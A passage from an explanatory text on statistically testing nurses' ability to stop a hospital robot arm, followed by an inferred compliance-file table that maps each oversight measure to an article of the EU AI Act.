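A single failure among the 60 trials raises the upper limit to 7.7%. The hospital could allow for this by running 93 trials and accepting one failure, which also keeps the limit at 5%. It must choose between the two rules before it starts, because if it kept testing after a failure until the limit fell to 5%, the 95% confidence level would no longer hold.

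Good oversight can also fail the test. With the cap at 6 centimetres per second and about 2% of responses late, nurses would pass all 60 trials only about one time in four. For a 90% chance of passing, the true failure rate has to be below 0.2%. Before the test, the hospital should therefore set the arm's speed well below the fastest speed the nurses can manage.

The formula also assumes independent trials. Sixty trials with one alert nurse provide little evidence about the night shift. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of trials per person and *r* measures how similar one person's results are to one another. If six nurses do ten trials each and *r* is 0.2, the 60 trials are equivalent to about 21 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 4.9% to about 13%. Testing 60 nurses once each would be ideal. Similarly,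 if the 60 trials are split evenly among six kinds of fault, the ten trials of each kind cannot rule out a 26% failure rate for that kind.

### A compliance file for the hospital robot

The results belong in a file that the manufacturer and the hospital keep jointly. The AI Act spreads its documentation duties over several articles and does not require a file in this form. The table's middle column gives the legal duty or recital behind each entry. The right-hand column gives an inference about what would satisfy it for this robot, and none of the figures there comes from the law.

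| Entry | In the AI Act | Inferred for this robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards a person can stop | Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (Article 14(2)) | Arm off its path at the capped speed, wrong patient, patient in pain. For each, the deadline and the measured response times |
| Hazards left to guards | The provider must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible (Article 9) | Patient sits up into the arm, sudden joint fault. For each, the guard responsible and its test results |
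| Operating limits | Oversight must match the risk, autonomy and context (Article 14(3)). Recital 73 adds built-in constraints where appropriate | 6 cm/s within 10 cm of a patient. Name of the person who approved it, the date, the evidence and the next review |
| Staffing | Overseers need competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) | One nurse per arm, button within reach, no other patient to watch, a change of task every 20 minutes |
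| Stop tests | Overseers must be able to halt the system in a safe state, as appropriate and proportionate (Article 14(4)(e)) | Weekly check that the arm brakes within 0.3 s, backs away and locks. 60 fault trials before routine use |
| Logs | The system must record events automatically (Article 12) | First deviation, button press, start of braking and standstill, each accurate to 10 milliseconds |
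| Triggers for withdrawal | The hospital must stop using the robot for as long as it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights (Article 26) | Contact above the force limit, a failed stop test, a guard out of order, or a retrained policy without new trials |

The file should list a person as the safeguard against a hazard only if the measured responses meet the deadline. A patient who sits up suddenly may cross the last 10 centimetres in 0.2 seconds, so the file should assign that hazard to the force limit, not to the nurse. This entry would also protect the nurse after an accident by showing that nobody had expected a person to prevent it. If neither a nurse nor a guard can deal with a hazard, the manufacturer has to redesign the robot or justify the remaining risk in writing.

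The entry on the speed cap should name someone at the hospital who can also lower the cap, and it should record the evidence for the cap as well as the signature. For example, the next reviewer could check an entry that reads "6 centimetres per second, because 2% of surprised people take longer than 1.42 seconds".

The 20-minute limit on watching is based on the vigilance experiments, which used duller tasks than scanning patients, so the hospital could extend the limit if its own late-shift trials showed no decline.

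The logs must be precise enough to reconstruct what the nurse could have done. At 6 centimetres per second, the arm moves 0.6 millimetres in 10 milliseconds, so the record would show almost exactly where it was at each step. Standards may eventually specify the log format. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the European logging draft and its international counterpart, ISO/IEC 24970, had both reached important stages but neither was final.

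Response times are also data about staff. If managers use a late press to discipline a nurse, other nurses will learn to press at every twitch of the arm, and the test will measure their fear of a reprimand rather than their oversight. After a late press, managers should first ask about the arm's speed, the display and how long the nurse had been watching, in line with Fink's warning about setting overseers up for failure.

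Staff have to be able to act on the triggers without holding a meeting first. A nurse on a night shift who sees the robot fail its weekly brake test should be able to take it out of service at once, and the file should name the person who may return it to service.
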